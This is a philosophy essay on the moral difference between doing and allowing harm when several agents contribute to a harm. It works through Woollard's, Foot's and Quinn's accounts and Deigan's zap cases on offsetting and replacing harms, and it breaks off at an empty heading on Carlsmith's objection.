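# Doing, Allowing and Replacing Harm When Several Agents Are Involved

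## The difference between doing and allowing harm

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. They call this the doctrine of doing and allowing, and they have mostly developed it using cases with one agent and one victim. It becomes harder to apply when several agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose a river carries 10 grams of a poison past a village every day, enough to make the villagers somewhat ill. A factory opens upstream and adds 5 grams a day. A stranger removes 5 grams a day between the factory and the village. The river still carries 10 grams a day past the village, and nobody is worse off than before. Did the factory do wrong?

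It seems about as plausible that the factory does harm as that it doesn't. Nothing has changed for anyone, yet the factory pours poison into drinking water and can hardly take credit for what a stranger does about it. Deciding whether it does harm requires a view of what doing harm is, and of why it should need more justification than allowing harm.

### The doctrine and the constraint

Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) starts from a matched pair of cases. In both, a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is stuck in its path. Bob could stop the boulder by driving his car in front of it, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He doesn't stop it, and it kills Victor. In Push, a stationary boulder blocks Bob's only route to the hospital. Bob pushes it, and it rolls down the slope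 and kills Victor.

Victor dies in both cases, but most people think that Bob may keep his car out of the way and that he may not push the boulder. According to Woollard, the obvious explanation is that Bob does harm in Push and merely allows it in Non-Interpose. Roughly, an agent does harm if they are the one whose conduct brings it about, and allows harm if they don't prevent a harm that they could have prevented and did not bring about.

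Accepting the doctrine means accepting a constraint, a moral rule that forbids an agent to act in a certain way even when doing so would lead to a better outcome. Philippa Foot illustrates this with two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die*. In each, a jeep driver has just enough time to reach five people before the tide drowns them. In Rescue I, the driver hears of another person in danger elsewhere and leaves him to die. In Rescue II, the other person is stuck on the narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. In both cases, five people live and one dies if the driver continues, but Foot thinks the driver may continue in Rescue I and must stop in Rescue II.

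Woollard defends a moderate constraint against doing harm, rather than an absolute one that would hold whatever was at stake. The protection is prima facie, meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. Saving five lives is not enough to justify running over the man on the road. Saving a million might be, but the doctrine sets no exact number. Woollard insists that the constraint keep some force in emergencies. She thinks that if a person's authority over his own body disappeared whenever something important was at stake, he would have it in little more than name.

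The constraint is also relative to the agent. Each person has to avoid doing harm himself, which is a different aim from keeping the total amount of harm-doing in the world as low as possible. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a mad murderer, known to keep his promises, who will kill two people unless you kill one. Under an agent-relative constraint you may refuse, although your refusal means two killings in place of one. (How a rule against killing can forbid the very act that would keep killings to a minimum is a puzzle of its own, which philosophers call the paradox of deontology.)

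The constraint against doing harm is easiest to see when the numbers are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm considers a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn onto a side track with five others on it. If doing harm needed no more justification than allowing it, the bystander could toss a coin. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. So even people who would turn a trolley from five people onto one seem to feel some resistance to doing harm, though they think a net saving of four lives can overcome it.

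### Rachels's objection

The best-known argument against the doctrine, from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), also uses a pair of matched cases. Two men each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones sneaks in with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water as Jones enters. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under if necessary, but the child drowns without his help.

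Rachels thinks that these cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and that Jones is no better than Smith. If so, the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight. The difference people feel between ordinary killings and ordinary cases of letting die would then come from other things that usually go with them, such as the killer's motive. Rachels was writing for doctors, and he concluded that if a doctor may let a patient die for humane reasons, a lethal injection given for the same reasons is no worse.

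Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He replies to Rachels that "harder to justify" does not mean "worse", using an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You have a right that the police stay out of your home, and the same right against other citizens. It takes less to justify the police entering without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

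This seems right about Smith and Jones. Both want the money and neither has any justification, so comparing them cannot show how much justification each kind of conduct would need. Bob, who is trying to save his own life, has a serious reason in both of his cases, but it appears to be good enough in only one. However, the reply does not show that the doctrine is true. As Woollard concedes in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, matched cases can establish at most that people treat the distinction as significant. To show that it is significant, one has to say what it consists in.

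### Foot, Quinn and Woollard on what the distinction is

Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how an agent is related to the sequence of events that led to the harm. A coroner picks out such a sequence when he names what someone died of, and we can then ask who started it. An agent does harm by starting a harmful sequence, or by sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped. He allows harm when he could stop a sequence already under way but does not, for example by leaving a leaking tap running. In her 1967 paper Foot also describes a kind of allowing that amounts to enabling, where someone removes an obstacle that was holding a sequence back, for instance by pulling out a plug. Her distinction differs from the one between acts and omissions, since an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

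Foot explains the moral weight of the distinction through rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to goods or services, and it typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help. Starting a fatal sequence of events is interference, but letting one run its course usually isn't. Foot makes an exception for diverting a sequence that already exists. She says we may not start a flood to stop a fire, but we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown. She treats switching a runaway tram from five people onto one the same way.

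Foot also mentions a case with two wrongdoers. A man sets out into the desert. One enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. Foot grants that it may be impossible to pick out a single fatal sequence here, and she then sets such complications aside. Cases like the factory and the stranger do involve such complications, so her account needs some addition before it yields a verdict on them.

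Quinn calls doing harm "harmful positive agency" and allowing it "harmful negative agency", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Agency is positive if the agent's contribution that most directly explains the harm is an action, and negative if it is a failure to prevent the harm. For example, holding someone's head under water is positive agency, while keeping a life preserver to oneself is negative agency.

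Quinn adds that inaction can sometimes count as killing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a train. You are riding to save some drowning people when you see someone tied to the rails ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you need it to reach them. Quinn counts this as killing because the train's motion serves your purpose. If you had left it running for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

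Quinn defends the doctrine by appealing to a person's ownership of his body. He argues that if others may injure someone whenever they would gain more than he would lose, that person has no real say over his own body, and it in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this argument would support almost any set of strong rights. For example, one could divide rights into those concerning the upper half of the body and those concerning the lower half, and give one group priority over the other. That division would be arbitrary, but she sees nothing in Quinn's argument that makes his own less arbitrary.

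Woollard builds on Foot's sequences by separating the facts that belong to a sequence from those that are only background conditions. In Push, the fact that the boulder rolled downhill is part of the sequence that killed Victor, while the fact that no wall stood in the way is background. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about his behaviour is background.

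Positive facts, such as a boulder's rolling, can be part of a sequence, but absences normally cannot. Woollard makes an exception when the absent thing belongs to the victim. On her view, if Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path and the boulder then hits Victor, Bob merely allows harm, but if the car is Victor's, Bob does harm. Woollard thinks the answer should depend on who owns the car, even though this may look suspicious, because for her the whole distinction is about intrusion. Philosophers disagree about how to classify the withdrawal of aid or protection in general, and Quinn counts all such removals as doing harm.

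She calls the two kinds of intrusion causal and normative imposition. When Bob pushes the boulder, his behaviour intrudes on something that belongs to Victor, his body, which is causal imposition. If morality required Bob to put his car in the boulder's path, Victor's needs would intrude on something that belongs to Bob, which is normative imposition. A body that really belongs to someone needs some protection against both, so there must be a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. This answers Howard-Snyder better than Quinn did, because it explains why the line should fall between doing and allowing in particular. But it assumes that our bodies belong to us in this strong sense, and someone who thinks that all conduct should aim at the best outcome has little reason to grant that.

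Woollard's account is also incomplete for cases involving other agents. She requires that the agent's behaviour be "suitably relevant" to the harm, and she notes that we usually don't say someone has done or allowed a harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another person's independent will. She leaves open what exactly that condition involves and whether it has any moral importance.

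### Intended harm and side effects

People often confuse the doctrine of doing and allowing with the doctrine of double effect. Under double effect, it is sometimes permissible to bring about a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to bring about the same harm as one's aim or as a means to that aim. Foot points out that harm can be aimed at or merely foreseen whether one does it or allows it. A tram driver who steers away from five people and kills one does harm without aiming at it, and would be glad if the man managed to jump clear. Someone who withholds food from a beggar because medical researchers need bodies allows harm and aims at it.

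Foot herself explains the tram driver case by the difference between doing and allowing harm. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as he can. She contrasts him with a judge who could frame and execute an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The judge must choose between killing one person and failing to save five, and the constraint against doing harm forbids the killing. In *Killing and Letting Die* she adds a case that double effect does not obviously explain. A manufacturer could make a substance that would save many lives, but the process would expose one person to deadly fumes. The death would be only a side effect, but Foot still thinks the manufacturer may not go ahead.

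In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Howard Nye argues that the distinction between doing and allowing is not enough on its own when a second agent is involved. You see a man named Alastair about to push a large bystander in front of a trolley, which would stop it from hitting five people, and you could call out a warning. The doctrine of doing and allowing seems to forbid you to push the bystander yourself but permit you, out of concern for the five, to keep quiet while Alastair does it. Nye sees this as an obsession with keeping one's own hands clean. He proposes a form of double effect on which benefits to some people count for less, or not at all, when they come at the expense of others, whatever anyone intends. This would explain why keeping quiet is wrong, provided someone can say precisely when a benefit comes at another's expense, and Nye admits that the existing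 proposals are controversial.

### Two accounts of harming

Foot, Quinn and Woollard could all agree that if the factory's poison harms the villagers, the factory does that harm rather than merely allowing it. Pouring poison into a river is an action, and it starts a sequence that leads towards other people's bodies. But this agreement would leave open whether the factory harms anyone.

On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it. On the causal account, an act harms someone if it causes a bad state for him, such as pain or illness, whatever would have happened otherwise. The two accounts usually agree, but they disagree in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer,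 tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. Franz did not harm the prisoner on the counterfactual account, because the prisoner is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, but he did on the causal account, because he caused the prisoner's suffering and death.

Howard-Snyder devised the case to show that a counterfactual test draws the line between doing and allowing in the wrong place, since it would classify Franz as merely allowing the death. The case is just as much a problem for a counterfactual account of harming. Shelly Kagan notes the opposite problem, that if I watch Maude drown when I could have pulled her out, she too is worse off than if I had acted differently. A test based only on what difference the agent's conduct made therefore cannot distinguish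 Push from Non-Interpose.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, keeps both accounts and treats them as two dimensions of harming. Behaviour can count as harming because it makes a difference to a harm or because it causally contributes to one, and either gives a moral reason against it. On this view, the doctrine of doing and allowing belongs to the causal dimension and explains why the reason against pushing the boulder is stronger than the reason against keeping the car out of the way, even though Bob's choice makes the same difference to Victor in both cases.

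On the counterfactual account, whether the factory harms the villagers depends on what the stranger would have done without it. If the stranger takes out 5 grams only because the factory put 5 grams in, the villagers would have drunk 10 grams without the factory, just as they do now, so the factory has not harmed them. If the stranger would have come along anyway, the villagers would have drunk only 5 grams without the factory. The factory then harms them by making them drink 5 grams a day more than they otherwise would, even though they are no worse off than before it opened.

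On the causal account, it matters where the factory's poison goes. If the poison mixes evenly, the factory's share is a third of what reaches the stranger's filter and a third of what gets past it. The villagers then swallow about 3.3 grams of the factory's poison each day. On Unruh's view, that contribution would be a reason against the factory's conduct even if the stranger acts only in response to that conduct. If the filter instead sits at the mouth of the factory's pipe and catches the factory's 5 grams, the factory contributes nothing to anyone's illness.

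## Making a harm worse and cancelling the increase oneself

Suppose the factory cleans the river itself. It still adds 5 grams of poison a day, but it also runs a filter downstream that removes 5 grams, so the villagers go on drinking 10 grams a day. This looks much better than leaving the cleaning to a stranger. But if the poison mixes evenly, about 3.3 grams of the factory's poison still reach the village each day, just as with the stranger's filter. Anyone who accepts a constraint against doing harm but thinks the factory may carry on has to explain why the constraint doesn't forbid it.

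### The zap cases

Michael Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, raises the problem with a simpler case. An evil agent, B, has a machine that will soon give an innocent person, C, a mildly painful zap. The more weight there is on a scale attached to the machine, the more the zap will hurt. The scale now holds 7 lb. A bystander, A, knows all this. She can take a weight off only if she adds one of her own or pays a large fee, and she has no other way to interfere.

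In Zap Non-Interference, A does nothing and the scale stays at 7 lb. Deigan thinks this is permissible as long as the fee is high enough, small differences in weight make only small differences to the pain, and A has no special duty towards C. In Zap Increase, A is tired of carrying a 1 lb weight and puts it on the scale without taking anything off. C gets an 8 lb zap, and A clearly acts wrongly.

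In Zap Offsetting (Negative), A has a 1 lb weight and would rather have a 2 lb one. She puts hers on the scale and takes a 2 lb weight off, which lowers the total from 7 lb to 6 lb. This seems permissible, because C is better off than if she had walked past, and she could not have done more for him without a significant cost to herself. In Zap Offsetting, all the weights are 1 lb. A has a red one and wants a blue one, so she puts the red one on the scale and takes a blue one off, and the total stays at 7 lb. Deigan thinks this is permissible too, since C seems to have no more to complain about than in Zap Non-Interference. Paying the fee would have been kind, but A didn't have to do it.

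Zap Offsetting matters most for the argument, because nobody gains anything from it except a person who likes blue. Deigan wants to know how a morality with a constraint against doing harm can permit it. (He takes that sort of morality as his starting point, though he says he has doubts about it himself.)

### The prevention account

The obvious explanation is that A harms C in Zap Increase but not in Zap Offsetting, because taking the blue weight off prevents the red one from doing any harm. Several philosophers explain carbon offsetting this way. John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that if you have a unit of greenhouse gas removed from the atmosphere for every unit you emit, you add nothing on balance, so your emissions do no harm and no injustice. William MacAskill says in *Doing Good Better* (2015) that buying carbon offsets differs from buying an indulgence for adultery, because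 an effective offset prevents your emissions from ever harming anyone. *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) gives a more general version. Where potential harms depend only on the global amount of something, it seems that you can prevent the harm from your own contribution by paying to reduce other people's.

One act can stop another from being harmful. Deigan describes someone who picks up a loaded gun, carefully unloads it, aims it at a person and pulls the trigger. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson describe a man, Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot and catches it before it lands. If he was certain to catch it, he hasn't harmed anyone, so nobody needs to make an exception for him.

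Deigan objects that A's conduct isn't like this, because preventing an act from doing harm requires interfering with the effects of that very act. Unloading my own gun prevents my pulling the trigger from harming anyone, whereas unloading someone else's gun may well save a life but does nothing about the bullet from mine. A takes off a blue weight that was there before she arrived, and this has no more effect on what the red weight does than on what the other six do.

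The red weight is still on the scale when the machine fires. A puts it there, it presses on the scale, the pressure contributes to a higher voltage, and the higher voltage makes the pain worse. No other cause preempts it, and no surplus makes it redundant. Removing it would lower the voltage, as would removing any of the other weights. Normally this would be enough to show that putting the weight there made the pain worse. Broome himself grants something similar about emissions when he says that an offset doesn't remove the very molecules one emitted, and that those molecules "will wreak their damage" all the same.

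If A had wanted to prevent her own act from harming C, she should have taken the red weight back off. But there seems to be no reason to insist on the red weight, since removing any other weight at least as heavy would do just as well. Similarly, a filter at the mouth of the factory's pipe would, in the strict sense, prevent the factory's poison from harming anyone, and John and colleagues say the same of a filter on a smokestack. A filter further down a well-mixed river would mostly catch poison from other sources.

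Deigan also uses a pair of duplicate cases to argue that adding the red weight increases the harm even when A removes a blue one. Suppose A takes the blue weight off before she puts the red one on, and will owe the fee if she doesn't add a weight afterwards. The scale goes from 7 lb to 6 and back to 7, which still seems permissible. In the second case, the scale holds 6 lb to begin with. A puts a red weight on it and leaves, so C gets a 7 lb zap instead of a 6 lb one. Here she plainly harms him. But from the moment she adds the red weight until C feels the zap, the two cases could be exactly alike. Deigan finds it plausible that if two causal chains are intrinsically identical all the way to the harmful event, either both acts increase the harm or neither does. Since adding the weight increases the harm in the second case, it must also do so in the first.

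### Why the usual exceptions don't cover the swap

If this is right, A does harm to C in Zap Offsetting and yet acts permissibly. That need not be a problem in itself, since hardly anyone thinks the constraint has no exceptions. It would be permissible to punch an innocent person if that were the only way to save a thousand others from being killed. Some philosophers write such exceptions into the constraint, and others say that the reason against harming still applies but is outweighed. On either view, the benefit has to be large, and the only benefit in Zap Offsetting is that A gets a weight in a colour she likes.

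The surgeon's excuse, that the operation is good for the patient on the whole, fails for the same reason. Deigan points out that a doctor may amputate your leg without your permission to save your life, but may not amputate your right leg to save your left one if you value them about equally. A moderate benefit to the doctor wouldn't justify it either. The exchange of weights likewise doesn't make C better off on the whole.

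To justify a harm, a benefit must also depend on that harm or on one at least as bad. A doctor who takes off your leg for his own modest benefit can't justify it by later saving your life with an unrelated procedure. Similarly, A didn't need to add a weight in order to remove one, since she could have paid the fee. This point seems less decisive than the others. A had no duty to pay, so one could reply that adding a weight was the only way of helping C that anyone could expect of her. The reply has some force in Zap Offsetting (Negative), where C ends up with a 6 lb zap instead of a 7 lb one, but not when the weights are equal, because then she isn't helping him at all.

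Consent doesn't explain the verdict either. C hasn't agreed to the swap, and anyone who says he would have agreed must still explain why he would accept this but not losing one leg instead of the other. Deigan thinks the swap would be permissible even if C explicitly objected. People may sometimes withdraw protection they have provided, but that doesn't explain the verdict, because A doesn't undo the removal of the blue weight by adding the red one, and each affects the scale on its own.

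### A constraint against unoffset increases

Deigan concludes that deontologists (those who accept constraints of this kind) are slightly wrong about what to forbid, and that they should forbid making a harm worse without offsetting the increase.

He constructs an offsetting case roughly as follows. Something intrinsically harmful will happen to someone whatever the agent does. How bad it will be depends causally on the size of some quantity at a certain time. Before then, the agent can both raise and lower the quantity. She offsets if she does something that raises it and something that lowers it by at least as much, so that the harm is no worse than if she had not intervened.

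A can cancel the increase without removing anything. She could, for example, tie a balloon with 1 lb of lift to the scale. In another of Deigan's cases, B has put 100 mg of poison in a well, and C will get a headache from the water. A gets $1,000 for adding another 10 mg, and she adds with it a $950 enzyme that neutralises at least 10 mg. If the enzyme neutralises exactly 10 mg and works evenly on all 110 mg, it neutralises only about 0.9 mg of A's poison, and the other 9.1 mg still contributes to C's headache. But the well contains 100 mg of active poison, just as it did before, and Deigan thinks A has acted permissibly.

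Greenhouse gas emissions may fit the recipe too, with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as the quantity. Buying meat may also fit, with the quantity being the demand that particular suppliers perceive within a particular period. Deigan doesn't try to settle either case. The recipe does exclude Zap Replacement, in which A stops B from zapping C and then gives C an equal zap herself, because all the harm C suffers comes from A.

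Deigan formulates the new constraint in two ways. His Conditional Offsetting Constraint is "Don't increase harm if you have not and will not fully offset it." This requires a definition of full offsetting. The obvious definition is that an agent fully offsets an increase if she also performs some act that lowers the same quantity by at least as much. This fails because it can count the same act more than once. Suppose A puts two 1 lb weights on the scale and takes one off. The scale holds 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 lb, exactly as in Zap Increase, so she should be in the wrong. But the definition counts her single removal as fully offsetting each of the two weights she added. If she added ten weights and took one off, C would get a 16 lb zap, and she would still have fully offset every one of them on this definition.

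Deigan suggests spreading an agent's decreases over all her increases in proportion to their size. Pairing each increase with its own decrease gets awkward when the sizes differ. If A adds a 1 lb weight and a 2 lb weight and ties on a balloon with 1 lb of lift, the balloon offsets 1/3 lb of the smaller weight and 2/3 lb of the larger. She needs another 2 lb of reduction to offset the rest. If she instead adds two 1 lb weights and takes one off, she has offset only half of each, so each addition violates the constraint.

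The Holistic Offsetting Constraint forbids an agent to let her net contribution to a harm be positive, where her net contribution is the sum of all her increases and decreases to that harm. If A adds two one-pound weights and removes one, her net contribution is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 lb. She has therefore violated the constraint, and we don't need to decide which weight she shouldn't have added. Deigan compares this to breaking a promise. It may have been fine to make the promise and to do each of the things one did instead of keeping it, but the pattern as a whole is wrong.

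Deigan thinks both versions handle these cases, but there is some reason to prefer the holistic one. Suppose A adds one weight and removes one, and an hour later, before the machine fires, she adds another. Under the proportional rule, her one removal now has to offset two additions. Her first addition, which would have been permissible if she had gone home after the removal, turns out to have violated the constraint. On the holistic version, she has simply added a net 1 lb.

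Both versions still forbid ordinary harms. Someone who punches a stranger contributes all of the resulting pain, which is certainly a positive amount. He couldn't fully offset that contribution and still have done harm, because with a net contribution of zero there would be no pain left. (Deigan later refines both versions so that an agent can't, for example, make a pain longer in exchange for making it milder.)

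### Does the added weight harm C?

The argument about the added weight doesn't seem to have received a direct published reply. Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, cites Deigan only in passing, among philosophers who endorse some form of Broome's argument. This is a little misleading, since Deigan agrees that offsetting can be permissible but rejects Broome's reason for thinking so. A defender of the old constraint can still reply, however, because whether the red weight harms C depends on what harming is.

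Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the counterfactual account precise by comparing how someone fares after an event with how they fare in the closest possible world without it. By this standard, as Deigan says, A clearly harms C in Zap Increase, because the scale would hold 7 lb instead of 8 without her act. Deigan then argues that A must still be harming C if she also removes a blue weight, since removing it doesn't change what the red weight does.

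But on a counterfactual account it also matters what A would have done otherwise. She can take a weight off only if she adds one or pays the fee, and presumably she isn't going to pay the fee. So if she hadn't added the red weight, she would have left the blue one where it was. The scale would still have held 7 lb, so she hasn't made C worse off by adding the red weight. The voltage would be lower if the red weight vanished just before the machine fired, with the blue one already gone, but it doesn't follow that the voltage would have been lower if A had never added the red weight.

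The counterfactual account has a different result if A takes the blue weight off first. The scale is then at 6 lb and would stay there if she did not add the red weight, so adding it harms C by 1 lb. Taking the blue weight off does not benefit him to make up for this, because if she had left it on, there would have been no swap and the scale would have stayed at 7 lb. If A instead adds the red weight first, adding it makes no difference to C, and taking the blue one off benefits him by 1 lb, because otherwise the scale would have held 8 lb. So the order determines whether the same swap, with the same result for C, involves a harm and no benefit or a benefit and no harm. This is a problem for the defender, because it is hard to believe that C's complaint could depend on the order in which A moves the weights.

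On the causal account, the order shouldn't matter. (According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, this account and the counterfactual one are probably both false.) But Deigan notes that on the crudest version of the causal account, even Zap Increase might not count as harming, since A only contributes to a zap that was coming anyway. He thinks Elizabeth Harman has a better version, on which A causes C to be in a particular bad state rather than a better one. It is hard to say which better state that is. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* (2015) makes such contrasts part of its analysis of harm. If we compare the red weight with an empty space on the scale, A has caused C to get a 7 lb zap rather than a 6 lb one, but if we compare the swap with no swap, she hasn't caused him anything worse. The defender can choose the second comparison, and nothing in the account shows that this is a mistake.

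Foot's and Woollard's accounts of doing harm don't settle the matter either. Deigan thinks Foot's account leaves the case undecided, since one extra weight neither starts the harmful sequence nor keeps it going. On Woollard's account, the added weight would be part of the sequence leading to C's pain, so A would do harm. But as Deigan reads her, removing a weight would also be part of that sequence, so A would harm C by making his zap milder, which can't be right. Deigan suggests repairing the account by counting only what makes a harm worse.

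The defender's best option is probably to judge all of A's actions together. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, Berkey considers a man who releases 100 units of a toxin into a river while boating and extracts 100 units on the same trip. Berkey says that if this is permissible, it is at least partly because the people downstream face no more expected harm than if he had done neither. Someone who applies the old constraint to whole courses of action can say much the same about A.

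This reply fits an account of harm proposed by Immerman, which *The worse than nothing account of harm* describes and then criticises. The account compares how the victim fares with how he would have fared if the agent had done nothing to him. Immerman uses it to deal with preemption. Suppose Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage, but would have dismembered him if he hadn't been applying what he learned in anger management. The philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been but worse off than if Knight had left him alone, so Knight has harmed him. If A had left C alone, C would have received a 7 lb zap. He does receive a 7 lb zap, so on this account A hasn't harmed him, whichever weight she moved first.

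This may be closer to what Broome had in mind. Baras reads him as holding that we do harm through the climate by making a net difference to the atmosphere, so someone who makes no net difference harms nobody. John and colleagues reject real carbon offsets because weather is unpredictable, but they grant that if harm depended only on the total mass of gas at some later date, adding gas and then removing the same amount would do no harm. Neither claim requires the offset to affect the particular molecules one emitted, so Deigan's point about the red weight refutes them only if one already accepts his view of harming.

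Baras himself doesn't think the net difference is all that matters. He imagines many people who each secretly put a little toxin into a supply of drinking water. You can add some and then extract the same amount, or add none, and the two options are otherwise morally equal. His intuition is that adding none is significantly better, because adding the toxin involves you in a harmful scheme. If he is right, A would do better to leave B's machine alone than to swap weights on it. This doesn't make the swap impermissible, but it casts some doubt on the claim that C has no more to complain about than in Zap Non-Interference. The intuition doesn't seem very strong, however, since Baras thinks emitting and offsetting is preferable to not emitting if it results in significantly less greenhouse gas, and he has no clear intuition about smaller reductions.

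The old constraint can therefore survive Deigan's argument if it applies to an agent's conduct as a whole, although it then looks much like his holistic constraint. Both permit A to swap a red weight for a blue one and forbid her to add two weights and take off one. They differ in Zap Replacement, where C is no worse off than if A had done nothing, but A has made a positive net contribution to the pain she herself inflicts.

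## Replacing one harm with another to the same person

In Deigan's Zap Replacement, A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C herself at the same voltage. If B's scale holds 7 lb, C gets a 7 lb zap, as he would if A swapped a red weight for a blue one or did nothing. Deigan still thinks that A acts wrongly, and it is hard to see what would entitle her to press the button.

He explains the difference by counting A's contributions separately for each harm. When she swaps weights, the only harm is the pain from B's machine, and her net contribution to it is 1 − 1 = 0 lb. In Zap Replacement there are two harms. A takes 7 lb off the pain from B's zap, which prevents it entirely, and adds 7 lb to the pain from her own. The holistic constraint forbids a positive net contribution to any one harm, so it forbids A's zap, because she contributes 7 lb to the pain she inflicts herself. Adding up her contributions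 to everything C suffers would instead give −7 + 7 = 0, the same as for the swap.

So a great deal depends on when two harms count as the same harm. If A's zap were the same harm that C would have received from B, A's net contribution would be zero and she would have done nothing wrong.

### Telling one harm from another

Deigan treats harms as events, and he admits that a full theory would have to say what exactly a harm is. He also assumes that events aren't especially fragile, meaning that a zap could have been somewhat different and still have been the same zap. His verdicts depend on this assumption. If the smallest difference made it a different zap, adding a weight to B's scale would prevent a 7 lb zap and bring about an 8 lb one, rather than make a harm worse. Trading a 1 lb weight for a 2 lb one, which leaves C with a 6 lb zap, would also bring about a new harm, so offsetting of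 this kind would become replacement. His verdicts also require a limit on how different a zap could have been, because if any zap that C gets this afternoon counted as the same one, Zap Replacement would become offsetting.

Suppose the machine is due to fire at noon, and A sets its timer back so that it fires at 12:01. It seems natural to say that she has delayed the zap rather than prevented one zap and given C another. He still gets 7 lb of pain, and her net contribution is zero. Now suppose there is no timer, and A switches the machine off just before noon and on again a minute later, when it fires. C feels the same pain at the same time as before, but he was safe for that minute and would have stayed safe if A had done nothing more. If she had waited a week before switching the machine back on, it would be very hard to deny that she had ended one threat and started another. Her net contribution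 therefore jumps from 0 to 7 lb somewhere between the timer case and the case where she waits a week.

Deigan's recipe for offsetting suggests where to draw the line, since it requires a harm that is impending independently of what the agent does. In the timer case, a zap is coming the whole time. Once A has switched the machine off, no zap is coming unless she causes one. This requirement seems to give sensible answers about delays. However, Deigan uses "impending" and "independently" in their ordinary senses, which are less helpful when the source of a harm changes gradually.

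Suppose A wants to exchange all seven weights on the scale for her own. She could swap them one at a time, adding each of hers before removing one of the others. The scale would never hold less than 7 lb, and each exchange would be just like the one Deigan permits, although by the end every pound on the scale would be hers. Or she could clear the scale and then load it with her seven weights. If an empty scale means no zap, C is briefly out of danger, and A then supplies everything that makes the zap hurt. This second method looks a lot like Zap Replacement, except that A uses a borrowed machine.

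If a harm stays the same as long as the same machine delivers it, A may either exchange the weights one by one or clear the scale first. If it stays the same only while the threat is unbroken, she may exchange the weights one by one but may not clear the scale first. The second view fits better with the verdict on Zap Replacement, but it makes what A may do depend on the order in which she moves the weights, which was also a problem for the counterfactual account of harming.

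### Longer but milder

Deigan thinks some exchanges are wrong even within a single harm. He imagines a machine with two scales, one setting the voltage of a zap and the other its length. Say C is about to get a zap of intensity 6 for 2 seconds. A moves some weights from one scale to the other, and C gets intensity 4 for 3 seconds instead. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its length, it comes to 12 either way, and A's net contribution is zero. Deigan doesn't think A may do this without C's consent.

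Deigan therefore revises the holistic constraint to read "Don't allow your net contribution to any aspect of a harm be positive." The aspects of a pain include its intensity, its duration and how widespread it feels. A has lowered the intensity by 2 but made the pain last a second longer, which violates the new version. He revises the conditional constraint in the same way, so an agent must offset each aspect she increases.

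The revision agrees with the natural view of the timer, because a zap at 12:01 need not be longer, stronger or more widespread than one at noon. It is less helpful if A redirects the zap from C's left hand to his right. None of the three aspects increases, but redirecting the zap seems uncomfortably similar to amputating someone's right leg to save his left. Either the location of a pain is an aspect too, or pains in different hands are different harms. Deigan tentatively defines an aspect, roughly, as a particular feature that helps to make the harm as bad as it is. He points out that this would pick out the pain's being half a second long, when he wants it to pick out the pain's length, and he leaves fixing the definition for elsewhere.

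The new version also forbids some acts that surely should be permissible for A. Suppose she can turn the zap of intensity 6 for 2 seconds into one of intensity 1 for 3 seconds. Its badness falls from 12 to 3, but it lasts a second longer. A defender of the constraint can reasonably say that the benefit to C justifies the violation, as it does for a surgeon, but then the constraint alone doesn't determine which exchanges are permissible.

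### Autonomy

It would help to know why the identity of a harm should matter. A common explanation of the constraint against doing harm appeals to autonomy, along the lines of Woollard's two kinds of imposition.

Deigan applies this explanation to offsetting, and at first it works well. If A had done nothing, she would not have imposed on C. Her conduct as a whole leaves him exactly as he would have been if she had done nothing, so she hasn't imposed on him by swapping weights either. Forbidding the swap would then be an unjustified demand on her. But all of this seems true of Zap Replacement too.

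A's zap and adding the red weight each make C worse off when taken by themselves, so this doesn't distinguish them. Another possible answer is that replacing a harm changes what happens to the victim, even if it doesn't change how well off he is. Suppose you would be indifferent between not being zapped and being zapped and given $200. Deigan finds it plausible that someone who zaps you and gives you $200 without your permission still violates your autonomy. However, A's zap can be intrinsically identical to B's, so that C doesn't suffer anything different. Deigan still thinks autonomy is a promising source for the constraint, but he doesn't see how it could explain why replacing a harm with an identical one is worse than adding to it and subtracting the same amount.

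Perhaps autonomy depends on who is imposing on C rather than on which harm he suffers. When A swaps weights, B is imposing on C and A alters that imposition without changing its size, whereas when A presses the button, she imposes on C herself. This seems to me roughly right, but the red weight also contributes to C's pain, and A put it there. A defender of this view has to explain why putting it there only changes B's imposition and is not a small imposition by A.

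### Carlsmith's objection

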